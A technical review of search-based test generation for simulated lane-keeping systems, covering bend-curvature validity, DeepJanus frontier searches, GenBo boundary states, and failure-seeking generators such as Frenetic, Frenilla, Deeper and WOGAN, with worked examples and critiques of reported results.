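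A car in a bend accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*, where *v* is its speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. At 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) and a radius of 47 feet (14.3 metres), the acceleration is 6.7²/14.3, or about 3.1 metres per second squared. That is 0.32 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of a falling object. At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), the speed limit in the second set-up of the 2021 contest, the bend needs a radius of about 120 metres to keep the acceleration at 0.32 *g*.

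| Speed | Sideways acceleration on a 14.3 m bend | Radius that gives 0.32 *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h (15 mph) | 0.32 *g* | 14 m |
| 40 km/h | 0.88 *g* | 39 m |
| 70 km/h | 2.7 *g* | 120 m |

Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt begin to slide at a sideways acceleration between 0.8 and 1 *g*, so the bend is at the limit of what a car can do at 40 km/h and far beyond it at 70 km/h. The 120 metres is also a low estimate, because design guidelines allow less sideways acceleration at higher speeds.

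The radius of 14.3 metres corresponds to a curvature of 0.07, the limit that Peltomäki and Porres use. The match suggests that the limit comes from the guidelines' figure for 15 miles per hour. If so, it suits the 2023 contest's tests of DAVE-2, which drove at up to 25 km/h, but not those of BeamNG.AI at up to 70 km/h. A stricter rule would have been awkward on a map 200 metres wide. At a radius of 120 metres, a U-turn is 240 metres across and doesn't fit. A quarter turn fits but takes about 190 metres of road, so few roads could have more than one real bend.

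Highway design guidelines don't determine which roads a lane-keeping system must handle, because they apply to roads that engineers are designing now, and many older mountain roads have tighter curves. According to Riccio and Tonella, ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, prescribes that developers identify unsafe situations and either demonstrate that these are sufficiently implausible or adopt countermeasures. A hairpin that breaks the guidelines may still be plausible. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless used the guidelines to judge the roads on which DAVE-2 began to fail, because the guidelines don't depend on the test tool.

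### What "valid" means for a fast car

In the contests, a road is valid if a car could drive it at some speed, even one well below the speed limit. According to *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition Self Driving Car Testing Track* (2025), BeamNG.AI can choose that speed, slowing down or speeding up depending on how sharp the bends are.

With a grip of 0.8 *g*, a car can take the 14.3-metre bend at about 38 km/h. Braking to that speed from 70 km/h at the same 0.8 *g* takes about 17 metres. A driver who knows the whole road in advance can easily do this, so if BeamNG.AI leaves the lane on such a bend, it probably braked too late or too little, and the failure is real. However, the failure concerns the choice of speed, so it may appear or vanish on the same road when a tester changes the speed limit or the driving style. One set-up of the 2021 contest had no speed limit.

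When a network predicts only the steering angle, another program chooses the speed. If that program holds 40 km/h through a bend with a 14-metre radius, even perfect steering may not keep the car in its lane, so leaving the lane is not evidence against the network. Testers therefore have to judge whether a road is valid at the speed the car was actually driving. They could do this after the drive, since logs such as freneticlib's include the car's speed. Dividing the square of the speed by the bend's radius at the point of failure gives the sideways acceleration needed to follow the road, and testers could list failures that would have needed more than about 0.8 *g* separately.

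### Light, weather, surface and slope

*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* defines a test scenario as a combination of the road, the environment (including weather and light) and the driving path. Its search changes only the road and keeps the sunny grass field used in the contests. Riccio and Tonella also fix the weather and elevation. Biagiola and colleagues say they restricted their contest in this way for simplicity.

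A test road described only by its geometry leaves out surface grip, weather and light, and the effect of these omissions depends on the system being tested. BeamNG.AI uses no camera images, so fog or a low sun would not affect it, but a slippery surface would. If rain halved the grip from 0.8 to 0.4 *g*, the highest speed for the 14.3-metre bend would fall from 38 to 27 km/h, and a planner that assumed dry asphalt would slide off roads it had driven without trouble. DAVE-2 steers from camera images, so glare, shadow and spray could affect it as well as poor grip. A network that steers well through every bend on a sunny day can still lose the lane markings on a straight road at dusk, and a search that changes only the geometry will not find that failure.

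Slope affects both what the camera sees and how the car handles, since a crest hides the road beyond it and a car can take a bend faster if the road banks towards the inside. Adding slope to an encoding looks fairly simple, because BeamNG's road editor already computes a spline's elevation separately from its course on the map. The search could therefore mutate a separate list of heights without changing the bends.

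Two experiments described earlier varied conditions beyond geometry, though neither was a search of this kind. Ul Haq and colleagues changed the weather and the road at once, so it is unclear from a single bad drive which of the two caused it. Stocco and colleagues corrupted the images, which isolates the effect on the network but leaves out the physical effects of bad weather, such as longer braking distances.

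Keeping conditions fixed lets a search try more roads in the same number of drives. Four kinds of light and three kinds of road surface make twelve combinations, so trying every road under all of them would have cut the number of roads CRAG tried with DAVE-2 from 134 to eleven. A search can instead mutate the conditions along with the road, but then it is harder to tell why a particular drive failed. Repeating the failed drive on a sunny day would show whether the road alone was enough to cause the failure.

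Weather also needs validity rules, and these can't be modelled on the geometric checks. A framework can compute whether a road crosses itself, but the fog density at which a lane-keeping system should hand control back to the driver depends on what its maker promises. Without a limit on density, a search will thicken the fog until the camera sees nothing, just as a search over bends without a curvature limit ends in a road that no car can drive.

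## Searching for the roads at which driving starts to fail

Riccio and Tonella designed a test generator called DeepJanus to look for roads on which driving only just fails, rather than to push roads as far past the point of failure as possible.

The roads at which driving starts to fail are called the frontier of behaviours. The frontier consists of pairs of similar roads, where the car stays in its lane on one road but leaves it on the other. The tester compares the frontier with the validity domain, the set of roads that the system must be able to handle. The system passes if the car starts to fail only on roads outside this domain. Any failure on a road inside it is a defect.

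Riccio and Tonella illustrate the idea with programs that recognise handwritten digits. A poor program starts to fail on fives that anyone would read as fives, while a good one starts to fail on shapes that might be a nine or no digit at all.

### How DeepJanus scores a pair of roads

Each member of the population in DeepJanus is a pair of roads, whereas in most genetic searches it is one test. The search begins with seeds, which are random valid roads that the network under test drives correctly. A seed has ten control points, the first at a fixed position and each of the others 25 metres from the one before it. DeepJanus makes a pair by copying a seed and mutating one of the copies. Later mutations move a control point on one road of a pair by 1 to 6 metres. If the new road breaks a validity rule, or is identical to its parent or its partner, DeepJanus tries again.

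Each pair gets two scores. The search tries to make the first as large as possible:

f₁ = sparseness − *k* × (distance between the two roads)

The distance is a weighted Levenshtein distance. The ordinary version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. DeepJanus applies the weighted version to angles and points sampled along the centre line of the road. Suppose one road turns by 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 10, 5 and 0 degrees at successive points, and another by 0, 5, 10, 15, 10, 5, 0 and 0. Both have the same bend, but it comes one point earlier on the second road. A position-by-position comparison finds six differences. The unweighted Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting a zero at the start of the first list and adding one at the end produces the second. The paper does not give the weights for these operations.

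Sparseness is a pair's distance from the nearest pair in the archive, which stores the frontier pairs found so far. To compare two pairs, DeepJanus matches their roads in both possible ways, averages the two road distances for each matching, and takes the smaller average. Riccio and Tonella included sparseness because their early searches without it got stuck in a tiny part of the frontier.

The second score uses the lane margins of the two drives, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the search tries to make it as small as possible:

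f₂ = *m*₁ × *m*₂ if the product is positive, otherwise −1

If the car keeps its lane on both roads, the product is positive and shrinks as either drive comes closer to failing. Two failed drives also give a positive product, because both margins are negative, so lowering the score can move a pair to the frontier from either side. When exactly one drive fails, the score is −1 whatever the margins are, so a pair with margins of 0.1 and −0.1 metres scores the same as a pair with 1.5 and −1.5. The second score therefore brings a pair to the frontier but doesn't make the two roads more alike.

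### One pair, step by step

The example below uses invented margins and distances for a lane 4 metres wide. It sets *k* = 0.01 and the archive threshold to 35, the values Riccio and Tonella used for roads. For simplicity, the nearest archived pair stays 50 units away during the first three steps.

| Step | Margin on A | Margin on B | f₂ | Distance A to B | Sparseness | f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
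| 1. B is a mutated copy of A | 0.9 m | 0.8 m | 0.72 | 8 | 50 | 49.92 |
| 2. B mutates again | 0.9 m | 0.3 m | 0.27 | 22 | 50 | 49.78 |
| 3. B mutates again | 0.9 m | −0.2 m | −1 | 34 | 50 | 49.66 |
| 4. A mutates towards B | 0.2 m | −0.2 m | −1 | 12 | 12 | 11.88 |

From step 1 to step 3, the pair improves on f₂ and gets slightly worse on f₁, so none of its three versions dominates another and the search can keep them all. At step 3 the pair reaches the frontier. Its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds the threshold, so DeepJanus adds it to the archive.

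At step 4 the two roads become much more alike, which makes them a better frontier pair. But f₁ falls because the nearest archived pair is now the step 3 version, only 12 units away. The score steers the search towards new parts of the frontier and does little to reward refining a pair already in the archive.

DeepJanus refines its results through the archive. When a new frontier pair lies within the threshold of an archived one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose roads are more alike. Here the step 4 pair, with a distance of 12, replaces the step 3 pair, with a distance of 34. This improvement changes f₁ by only 0.22, because *k* is so small. DeepJanus sets no upper limit on the distance between the two roads, so a pair with rather different roads stays in the archive if no better pair turns up nearby.

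The threshold determines how finely the archive covers the frontier. A lower threshold admits more pairs that resemble one another. Riccio and Tonella recommend setting the threshold above the smallest distance within a random set of diverse roads, then adjusting it based on how many pairs end up in the archive.

To avoid getting stuck, DeepJanus can also replace up to two of its most dominated pairs in each generation with new ones, preferably made from seeds that haven't yet led to an archived pair. With 12 pairs and 100 generations, one run mutates and simulates at least 1,200 roads. A road took about 80 seconds with DAVE-2 in the 2023 contest, and at that rate 1,200 roads would take about 27 hours.

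### A well-trained and a poorly trained DAVE-2

Riccio and Tonella trained two copies of DAVE-2 with the same settings. They trained one well, on a set that included 30 varied roads, and the other poorly, on a single road shaped like a sine wave. They ran DeepJanus ten times on each copy, with the car driving at 15 miles per hour. A failing road counted as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 14.3 metres, the highway guideline for that speed.

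| | Well-trained | Poorly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Failing frontier roads | 142 | 229 |
| Of these, valid | 1 | 56 |
| Average tightest bend, valid roads | 14.4 m | 15.0 m |
| Average tightest bend, invalid roads | 11.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Inner frontier radius | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Outer frontier radius | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The good model failed on only one valid road, which met the guideline by just 11 centimetres. The poor model failed on many more valid roads, but these made up only 24% of the frontier roads on which it failed.

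The frontier radius in the last two rows is the average distance of the frontier roads from a reference road that any system should handle, in this case a straight one. It is unrelated to the radius of a bend. The inner radius is the average for the roads on which the car kept its lane, and the outer radius is the average for those on which it left the lane. A larger value should mean that the network can cope with roads less like a straight line.

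The inner radius was about 6% larger for the good model (*p* = 0.018), and the outer radius was 3% larger (*p* = 0.093). The paper calls both differences significant, but the *p*-value for the outer radius is above the usual limit of 0.05, which the paper applies elsewhere. Ten runs per model may be too few to confirm such a small difference. The radius separates the two models much less clearly than the number of valid failing roads does.

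Riccio and Tonella also showed crowdworkers images of two failing roads, one from each model's frontier, and asked which was easier to drive. Two people judged each pair. In 79 cases both chose the poor model's road, in 9 both chose the good model's, and in 12 they disagreed. These add up to 100, but ten surveys of nine comparisons each should give 90. The extra ten may be the attention checks, questions with an obvious answer. Even if all ten counted towards the poor model's roads, removing them would leave 69 against 9.

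### From the frontier to the quality of the model

The same model did better on the valid roads, the frontier radius and the human judgements, so DeepJanus can distinguish a DAVE-2 trained on varied roads from one trained on a single road. But Riccio and Tonella deliberately made that difference large. Developers more often have to choose between versions that differ slightly, and comparing two models isn't enough to determine how small a difference the method would detect.

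The planted fault was a lack of variety in the poor model's training road, which repeated the same bend, alternately to the left and to the right. The road followed *y* = 10 sin(*x*/10), in metres, which gives a radius of 10 metres at every crest. The model had therefore trained on tighter bends than those on the 56 valid roads where it failed.

The good model's result depends heavily on where the guideline sets the limit. At 15 miles per hour, a bend with a radius of 11.4 metres, the average for its invalid roads, requires a sideways acceleration of 0.40 *g*, about half of what ordinary tyres can provide on dry asphalt. Tyres would therefore have enough grip at this speed for a car to follow most of the good model's frontier roads, although the paper describes these roads as more difficult "or even impossible to drive".

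Blattner and colleagues set a different limit, allowing bends down to a radius of 10 metres. If the tightest bends roughly follow a bell curve around their averages, about 86% of the good model's failing frontier roads would be valid under that limit, as would about 97% of the poor model's. The poor model would still look worse, but the good one would no longer pass the check.

The low share of valid roads also depends on which roads the search tried. Neither score rewards a road for meeting the guideline, and sparseness pushes the search towards unusual shapes. The good model may fail on valid roads that DeepJanus never tried. A tester could check this by rejecting every mutation that breaks the guideline and seeing whether the search still finds frontier pairs.

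Other, less obvious choices also affect the comparison. Each search started from roads that its own model could already drive, so the starting points differed. Riccio and Tonella chose the archive threshold after preliminary runs, and another value would change how many roads the archive holds and possibly their average distance from the straight road. They report that other reference roads led to the same conclusions, but give no figures. They tested only one speed, and at a higher speed the frontier and the guideline would both shift, possibly by different amounts.

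The digit experiment used people instead of a guideline to decide which inputs were valid. The good program recognised 99% of the standard test images, but people correctly read 69 of the 90 misclassified digits from its frontier, compared with 82 of 90 for a program that recognised 84%. By that standard, most of the good program's frontier was inside the validity domain. If a group of drivers had judged which roads a car should be able to handle at 15 miles per hour, the good DAVE-2 might also have done less well.

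The paper also has no baseline for roads. It compares DeepJanus with DLFuzz only on digits, and DLFuzz alters individual pixels, so it can't test a moving car. A comparison with random mutation of the seed roads, using the same number of drives, would have shown how much of the frontier the two scores help to find.

### Changing the car's state instead of the road

In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella look for the boundary on a single fixed track. Their tool, GenBo, changes the car's position, direction and speed at the start of the test. A boundary pair consists of two starting states, one from which the network keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds and one from which it doesn't. Unlike DeepJanus, GenBo limits how much the two states may differ, to 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. In one pair, the car started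 with the same position and direction, but kept its lane at a starting speed of about 24 km/h and left it at about 27 km/h.

GenBo's mutations always make a state harder, by moving the car further from the lane centre, turning it further from the direction of the road or raising its speed. After up to three mutations, GenBo tests the hardest pair. If the car fails from both states, GenBo goes back to a pair in the middle of the sequence and repeats until it finds one success and one failure. This binary search needs few drives, but it relies on difficulty rising with each mutation. Biagiola and Tonella confirmed that the car's largest distance from the lane centre tends to increase along the sequence.

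The study tested four versions of DAVE-2, saved at different points in one training run, and the autopilot that had produced the training data. Every version could complete the training track. Boundary pairs can change from pass to fail when repeated, so the study ran each pair several times.

| Driver | Boundary pairs per run | Boundary radius | Recovery from other drivers' boundary states |
|---|---|---|---|
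| DAVE-2, first version | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| DAVE-2, second version | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
| DAVE-2, third version | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| DAVE-2, final version | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

The boundary radius is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the failing states the search found and the easiest possible start, a stationary car in the middle of its lane and parallel to it. It separates the first version of DAVE-2 from the other drivers but is about the same for the rest. The autopilot and the third version have the same radius, although the autopilot recovered from far more of the states that troubled other drivers. Because the radius is an average over failures, it will be similar for two drivers that fail only in extreme states, even if one fails much more often. DeepJanus's frontier radius has the same weakness.

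The last column separates the drivers better because it comes from placing each driver in the others' boundary states. The first version recovered from 30% of the states that the second version could only just handle and 20% of those that the second version could not handle. The second version recovered from 99% of the states that the first version could only just handle and 96% of those that the first version could not. A tester could run the same test on roads by having each DAVE-2 drive the other's frontier roads. That would compare the models directly, without a guideline, a reference road or a measure of distance.

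GenBo can also help improve a network. Biagiola and Tonella had the autopilot drive from the failing states, recorded the images and its steering, and retrained the two best versions of the network with this data added. Across eight new tracks, the average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for the third version and from 18.8% to 32.5% for the final one. Both retrained versions still failed every time on several tracks. Retraining with boundary states from a simpler evolutionary search, which found fewer of them, raised the rates to 22.8% and 19.5%.

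These gains may not come from the boundary. The new images show the car off-centre or at an angle, so they may help for the same reason as the shifted images that NVIDIA added when it first trained DAVE-2. Retraining on drives that start at random off-centre positions would show how much the boundary itself contributes.

Failures found this way are also harder to interpret as defects. GenBo can start the car at 30 km/h with its centre on the edge of the lane and its body at 20 degrees to the road. The paper argues that its limits keep the starting states to ones the driver could reach, but a network that steers well may never put the car in such a position. On a DeepJanus road, the car starts normally and gets into a bad position through the network's own steering.

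### Measuring the boundary along one axis

DeepJanus and GenBo return a different, scattered set of pairs for each driver. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) instead puts every driver through the same series of tests, in CARLA scenes with obstacles or traffic that require more than lane-keeping. Each series varies one measured quantity in small steps. In one, two parked cars narrow the free width of the road from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 steps, and each driver attempts each step three times.

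At each width, Bulat and colleagues estimate how likely the driver is to attempt the gap and how likely it is to get through without contact. Each boundary is the width at which the likelihood crosses 50%, with an interval for the variation between runs. This treats the change from success to failure as gradual, which suits a simulator that can give different results for the same test. Estimating the two likelihoods separately also distinguishes a driver that stops from one that crashes. TFv6, a network that steers from camera, lidar and radar data, attempted gaps down to about 2.82 metres and got through without contact down to 2.84. SimLingo, a network built on a vision-language model, attempted every gap, even when parked cars closed the road completely, but needed at least 3.38 metres to get through without contact.

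Two of the series vary the free width, and they rank the drivers differently. SimLingo needed the widest gap of any driver between the parked cars, but the narrowest between a vending machine and a row of street barriers, where it got through cleanly down to 2.44 metres. HiP-AD, a network with six cameras, was the best of the sensor-based drivers between the parked cars, at 2.51 metres, and the worst at the barriers, at 2.85. With a frontier around a reference road, the ranking may likewise depend on which kind of road the search happens to find, because one network may cope better with a single tight bend and another with a quick sequence of gentler ones.

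Bulat and colleagues label each variant as passable or blocked by measuring the gap rather than by whether an expert program can drive through it. In a series where a vending machine stuck out into the lane, their rule-based expert touched the machine in all 36 drives, although the gap was always at least 2.32 metres wide and the car was 1.84 metres wide. Similarly, an autopilot used to check frontier roads can show that a road is drivable by keeping its lane, but a road where it fails may still be drivable.

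A similar test for lane-keeping could tighten one bend from a radius of 20 metres to 8 in half-metre steps. With three drives at each radius, it would take 75 drives, compared with 1,200 or more for a run of DeepJanus, and the result would be in metres. But the tester has to choose in advance which property of the road to vary. DeepJanus can move any control point of a road, so it may find a failing combination of bends that nobody thought to measure.

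### Aiming at failures that a driver could have avoided

DeepJanus checks a road against the guideline only after the search has finished. *ScenePilot* (2026) instead makes physical feasibility part of the search target. It generates traffic scenes between the driving model's limit and the physical limit, where a car could resolve the situation but the model under test does not. According to *ScenePilot*, earlier methods tended either to pursue as many failures as possible or to concentrate on the physical limit, and left this band largely unexplored.

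Physical solvability is a looser condition on roads than a design guideline. The good DAVE-2's frontier roads required about half the available grip on average, so most of them probably meet the physical condition but not the guideline. Under the physical definition, failures on these roads would count as defects of the network, whereas Riccio and Tonella treated the roads as evidence of its quality. The physical limit is the better test of whether a network steers as well as physics allows, while the guideline is better for checking whether it is good enough for roads built to that guideline.

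*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from drives that went well. Foresee forecasts where the car could be a little later, marks the moments at which the car nearly failed, and makes small changes to the scenario around each one. In CARLA, it exposed 129% more failures than a random approach and was 2.49 times as fast. Compared with a leading failure predictor, it exposed 38% more and was 1.42 times as fast. Like DeepJanus, Foresee approaches the boundary from the safe side, but it looks for failures beyond the boundary and doesn't record the boundary as pairs.

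This saves drives because it can guide the search before a complete pair has been found. The lane margin already gives DeepJanus a simple version of the same signal. A forecast could add information that the margin lacks, since a car 0.4 metres from the edge of its lane is in less danger if it is heading back to the centre than if it is heading out.

### What lies between two tested roads

A frontier pair shows that driving changes from success to failure somewhere between two roads, but not what happens on other roads nearby or whether the outcome changes more than once between the two. One response is to learn a model of the boundary from the tests. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) uses regression trees or logistic regression to locate the region between passing and failing tests, and generates further tests there. The resulting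 model can predict the outcome of tests that nobody has run.

For roads, such a model would be most useful if its inputs were quantities that an engineer recognises. An engineer can check the rules from a tree that splits on bend radius and speed against the guideline, but can't do this for a tree that splits on the *x* coordinate of the sixth control point, even if it predicts failures equally well.

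The boundary also depends on how badly the network steers. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) evolves a population of driving scenarios together with a population of behaviours of the system's machine-learning component, and looks for combinations close to the hazard boundary. For a steering network, the behaviours could be patterns of steering error. The search would then show how large the errors can get on each road before the car leaves its lane.

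Boundary searches for image classifiers are harder to adapt to lane-keeping systems. Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), edits images by changing the internal codes of an image-generating network, and moves each image towards the class that the classifier ranks second. A network such as DAVE-2 outputs a single steering value, so there is no second-ranked class to move towards.

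In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained two small steering networks for a simulated highway in CARLA and two for an arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They test-drove all four with a lane-departure limit of 2.19 feet (67 centimetres). To cover the gap between tests, they then computed, without further driving, how far the steering could drift at every strength of a disturbance between two captured images.

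The method, bound propagation, uses the network's trained weights to pass a whole range of inputs through the layers at once. It returns a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the output range is narrow, no image between the two can cause a large change in steering. If it is wide, the network may misbehave, or the calculated range may be wider than the true one, so a drive is needed to find out which. Ghalan and colleagues report that the method found conditions under which the network trained only on clear weather failed. They describe their evidence for failures between the test cases as preliminary.

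The guarantee covers steering on images between two captured ones, so small errors can still add up to a lane departure, as in offline testing. The method also requires that one image change continuously into another. Fog can thicken gradually over a fixed view, but when a bend tightens, the car takes a different path and its camera records different images from then on.

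## Generators that look for as many failures as possible

A run of DeepJanus takes at least 1,200 drives and maps the boundary between success and failure. Most road generators instead have a fixed time, usually two or three hours, to find as many roads as possible on which the car leaves its lane, preferably roads that differ from one another. A single failing road proves that a system can fail, but Peltomäki and Porres argue that several different ones help developers find the cause.

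These generators differ mainly in how they choose the next road to simulate. Simulation takes most of the time. In Peltomäki and Porres's experiments, BeamNG.tech needed about 30 seconds per road, while retraining their neural networks took less than 0.02 seconds. A generator can therefore save time by doing a lot of computing to avoid one useless simulation.

### What random roads already find

The simplest generator draws roads at random and ignores the test results. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) tested this with BeamNG.AI driving in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*. They set no speed limit and counted a failure when more than 95% of the car was outside its lane. Their random generator draws five curvature values, and about 48% of these draws gave a valid road, compared with 0.36% when they drew six random points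 on the map.

In two hours, the car drove an average of 338 random roads in the simulator and failed on 8.7 of them, which is about one failure in 39 drives, or one every 14 minutes. A developer who needs only one failing road for BeamNG.AI under these conditions has little reason to use anything more complicated than random generation.

Klück and colleagues report that their genetic algorithm over Bézier curves found at least one failing road in every trial, whatever its settings. This is weak evidence for the algorithm, because random roads also produced a failure in all 20 of Peltomäki and Porres's later runs with BeamNG.AI.

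### Frenetic and its successors

Frenetic, which Ezequiel Castellano and colleagues entered in the 2021 contest, is a genetic algorithm over curvature values. According to Peltomäki and colleagues, it begins with random roads of 15 to 25 points, in which each curvature value differs from the one before it by at most 0.05. It then mutates the roads it has already simulated. If the car kept its lane, the mutations explore new shapes. If the car failed, Frenetic rearranges the road in one of four ways.

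The table shows the four rearrangements for an invented road with six curvature values, where positive values are bends to the left.

| Change | Curvature values |
|---|---|
| Failing road | 0, 0.01, 0.06, −0.03, 0, 0.02 |
| Reverse the points, so the car starts at the far end | −0.02, 0, 0.03, −0.06, −0.01, 0 |
| Reverse the list of curvatures | 0.02, 0, −0.03, 0.06, 0.01, 0 |
| Swap the two halves | −0.03, 0, 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.06 |
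| Mirror the road | 0, −0.01, −0.06, 0.03, 0, −0.02 |

All five roads have bends of the same sharpness, but in a different order or direction. This is an efficient way to multiply failures, but it adds little variety. If the halves have equal length, combining the four changes gives at most eight different roads, including the original. New kinds of failure have to come from mutating roads that passed.

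The rearranged roads are still different tests. The car drives in the right-hand lane, so it is on the outside of a left bend and the inside of a right one. If the centre line of the road has a radius of 14.3 metres and each lane is 4 metres wide, the middle of the car's lane has a radius of 16.3 metres in a left bend and 12.3 metres in a right bend. At the same speed, the right bend requires about a third more sideways acceleration, so a car may keep its lane on one road and leave it on the mirror image.

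Frenetic is the basis for both *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*, which adjusts road points, and Frenilla, the 2024 generator by Blattner and colleagues. Frenetic's score is the car's distance from the lane centre, but good drivers also move outward before a bend. Blattner and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a prediction from a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained it on 12,561 road segments, each 50 metres long, from roads that a car had already driven in a simulator. For each point on a road, it predicts how likely the car is to be out of bounds there.

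The genetic algorithm then runs without the simulator. In each of 50 rounds, Frenilla creates new roads in four ways:

- crossover at one point, with probability 0.8;
- crossover at two points, with probability 0.4;
- swapping two segments, with probability 0.4;
- inserting a new bend, with probability 0.2.

The generator keeps the 3,000 roads with the highest total predicted risk, then narrows these to the 2,000 that differ most from the rest, as measured by each road's median distance to all other roads in the pool. It runs the roads in the simulator only after the last round.

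Of the 1,174 roads that Blattner and colleagues simulated, about 64% made BeamNG.AI fail. On its validation data, their predictor identified only 52% of the points where the car was out of bounds and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The high failure rate still suggests that a model trained on old drives can pick out hard roads with little computation.

Blattner and colleagues also compare Frenilla's average of 509 failures in two hours of simulation with the 20 to 25 that Frenetic found in the 2021 contest. This doesn't show that Frenilla is twenty times better, because the contest recorded a failure only when at least 85% of the car was outside the lane. Frenilla's paper gives a tolerance of 30% in one place and requires 85% of the car to stay inside the lane in another, and either rule counts much smaller departures as failures. Frenilla's two hours also exclude the time spent generating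 roads and the drives that supplied its training data. It ran about 800 roads in that time, or 9 seconds each. The random roads described above took about 21 seconds each, so Frenilla's roads were probably shorter.

Many of Frenilla's roads also resemble its training roads. Blattner and colleagues treat two generated roads as duplicates if the distance between them is below 0.2, and only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were farther than that from every training road. They did not run Frenetic or random generation under their own conditions, and they acknowledge that an identical set-up would have made the comparison with Frenetic stronger.

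### Deeper

Deeper also relies on evolution but mutates control points. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* adds four search algorithms to the 2021 version, all of which look for roads that maximise the car's distance from the lane centre. One is an ordinary genetic algorithm, and two are evolution strategies that differ in which roads survive. If 10 roads have 20 children, the (μ + λ) strategy keeps the 10 hardest of all 30 roads, while (μ, λ) keeps the 10 hardest children, even if a parent was harder.

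The fourth algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, gives each road a velocity, which is a list of changes to apply to its numbers:

new velocity = *w* × old velocity + *c*₁*r*₁ × (this road's best version − current road) + *c*₂*r*₂ × (best road of all − current road)

Here *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are settings, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each road tends to move towards its own hardest version so far and towards the hardest road in the swarm.

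The (μ + λ) strategy found considerably more failures than the other tools when the driving limits were loose, and each of the four new versions found at least one failure in every experiment. The comparison covers five entries from the 2021 contest, including Frenetic and the older Deeper, but not random roads, so it indicates which search works best but not how much better any of them is than drawing roads at random.

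### WOGAN

WOGAN learns during the test which roads are hard and uses a neural network to propose more of them. It builds on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into examples and a critic that learns to tell these examples from real ones. Training them usually requires a collection of real examples, in this case failing roads, which a tester doesn't have at the start. So WOGAN begins with random roads and gradually shifts the training data towards harder ones.

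Each simulated road gets a robustness score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the car fails and 1 if no part of it ever leaves the lane. With a budget of 300 drives, Peltomäki and Porres run WOGAN as follows:

1. Draw 75 random valid roads, simulate them, and store each road with its score.
2. Train a predictor on all the stored roads to estimate a road's score from its curvature values.
3. Pick a batch of 32 stored roads, mostly hard ones.
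4. Train the critic and the generator on the batch. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once.
5. Let the generator propose roads until the predictor accepts one. Simulate it and store the result.
6. After every three new drives, go back to step 2. Stop after 300 drives.

The predictor is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. It outputs one number for the whole road, unlike Frenilla's transformer, which gives a risk for each point. Each training round makes 10 passes over all the stored roads. The error measure gives the most weight to errors at the two ends of the scale, one of which consists of roads on which the car almost fails. Its main term is the squared difference between *F*(predicted score) and *F*(true score), where *F*(*x*) = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) and *u* = 0.98*x* + 0.01. Predicting 0.05 for a road that scored 0.01 therefore adds about 50 times as much to this term as predicting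 0.54 for one that scored 0.50.

When WOGAN builds a training batch, it first gives each newly simulated road a separate chance to join, so that fresh results aren't overlooked. It then ranks the stored roads by score and considers only the hardest share *Q* = 0.1 + 0.4*R*. *R* falls steadily from 1 after the random phase to 0 at the end, so the share shrinks from the hardest half of the roads to the hardest tenth. The algorithm sorts these roads into ten bins of equal width by score and gives the hardest bin a weight of 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1. It draws a bin according to the weights, then a random road from that bin, without replacement.

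WOGAN's published pseudocode computes *R* by dividing the number of remaining drives by the 75 random drives. This makes *R* equal to 3 at the start and *Q* larger than 1, which contradicts the description in the text. A reimplementation should instead divide by the 225 drives that follow the random phase.

**The two networks.** The generator turns ten random numbers between −1 and 1 into a list of curvature values. If *r* is a road from the batch, *g* a generated road and *m* a random mixture of the two, the networks minimise

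critic loss = *C*(*g*) − *C*(*r*) + 10(‖∇*C*(*m*)‖ − 1)²

generator loss = −*C*(*g*)

The critic learns to give higher values to the hard stored roads than to generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the values of its roads. The last term of the critic loss keeps the critic's slope close to 1. With this limit, the difference between the critic's average values for the two sets of roads approximates the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the roads of one set to turn it into the other. Generators trained this way are less likely to produce the same output repeatedly. The critic gets five updates for each generator update. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

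WOGAN simulates a road only if its predicted score is below a threshold, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 − 0.95ⁿ after *n* candidates. Suppose the first six valid candidates have predicted scores of 0.62, 0.30, 0.71, 0.24, 0.55 and 0.48. After five candidates the threshold is 0.226, which is below the best prediction of 0.24. After six it is 0.265, so WOGAN simulates the fourth candidate. If the predictor rates every candidate at about 0.6, WOGAN needs 18 candidates before it accepts one. The rising threshold lets WOGAN favor good roads when they are available without getting stuck when they aren't.

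The first version of WOGAN, from 2022, followed the same plan with 60 random roads and retrained after every drive. Peltomäki and colleagues compared it with random generation and a slightly modified Frenetic. Each generator had 20 two-hour runs, and the two hours included all training time.

| Average per run | Random | Frenetic | WOGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads simulated | 338 | 201 | 254 |
| Failures | 8.7 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
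| Failures per 100 roads | 2.6 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
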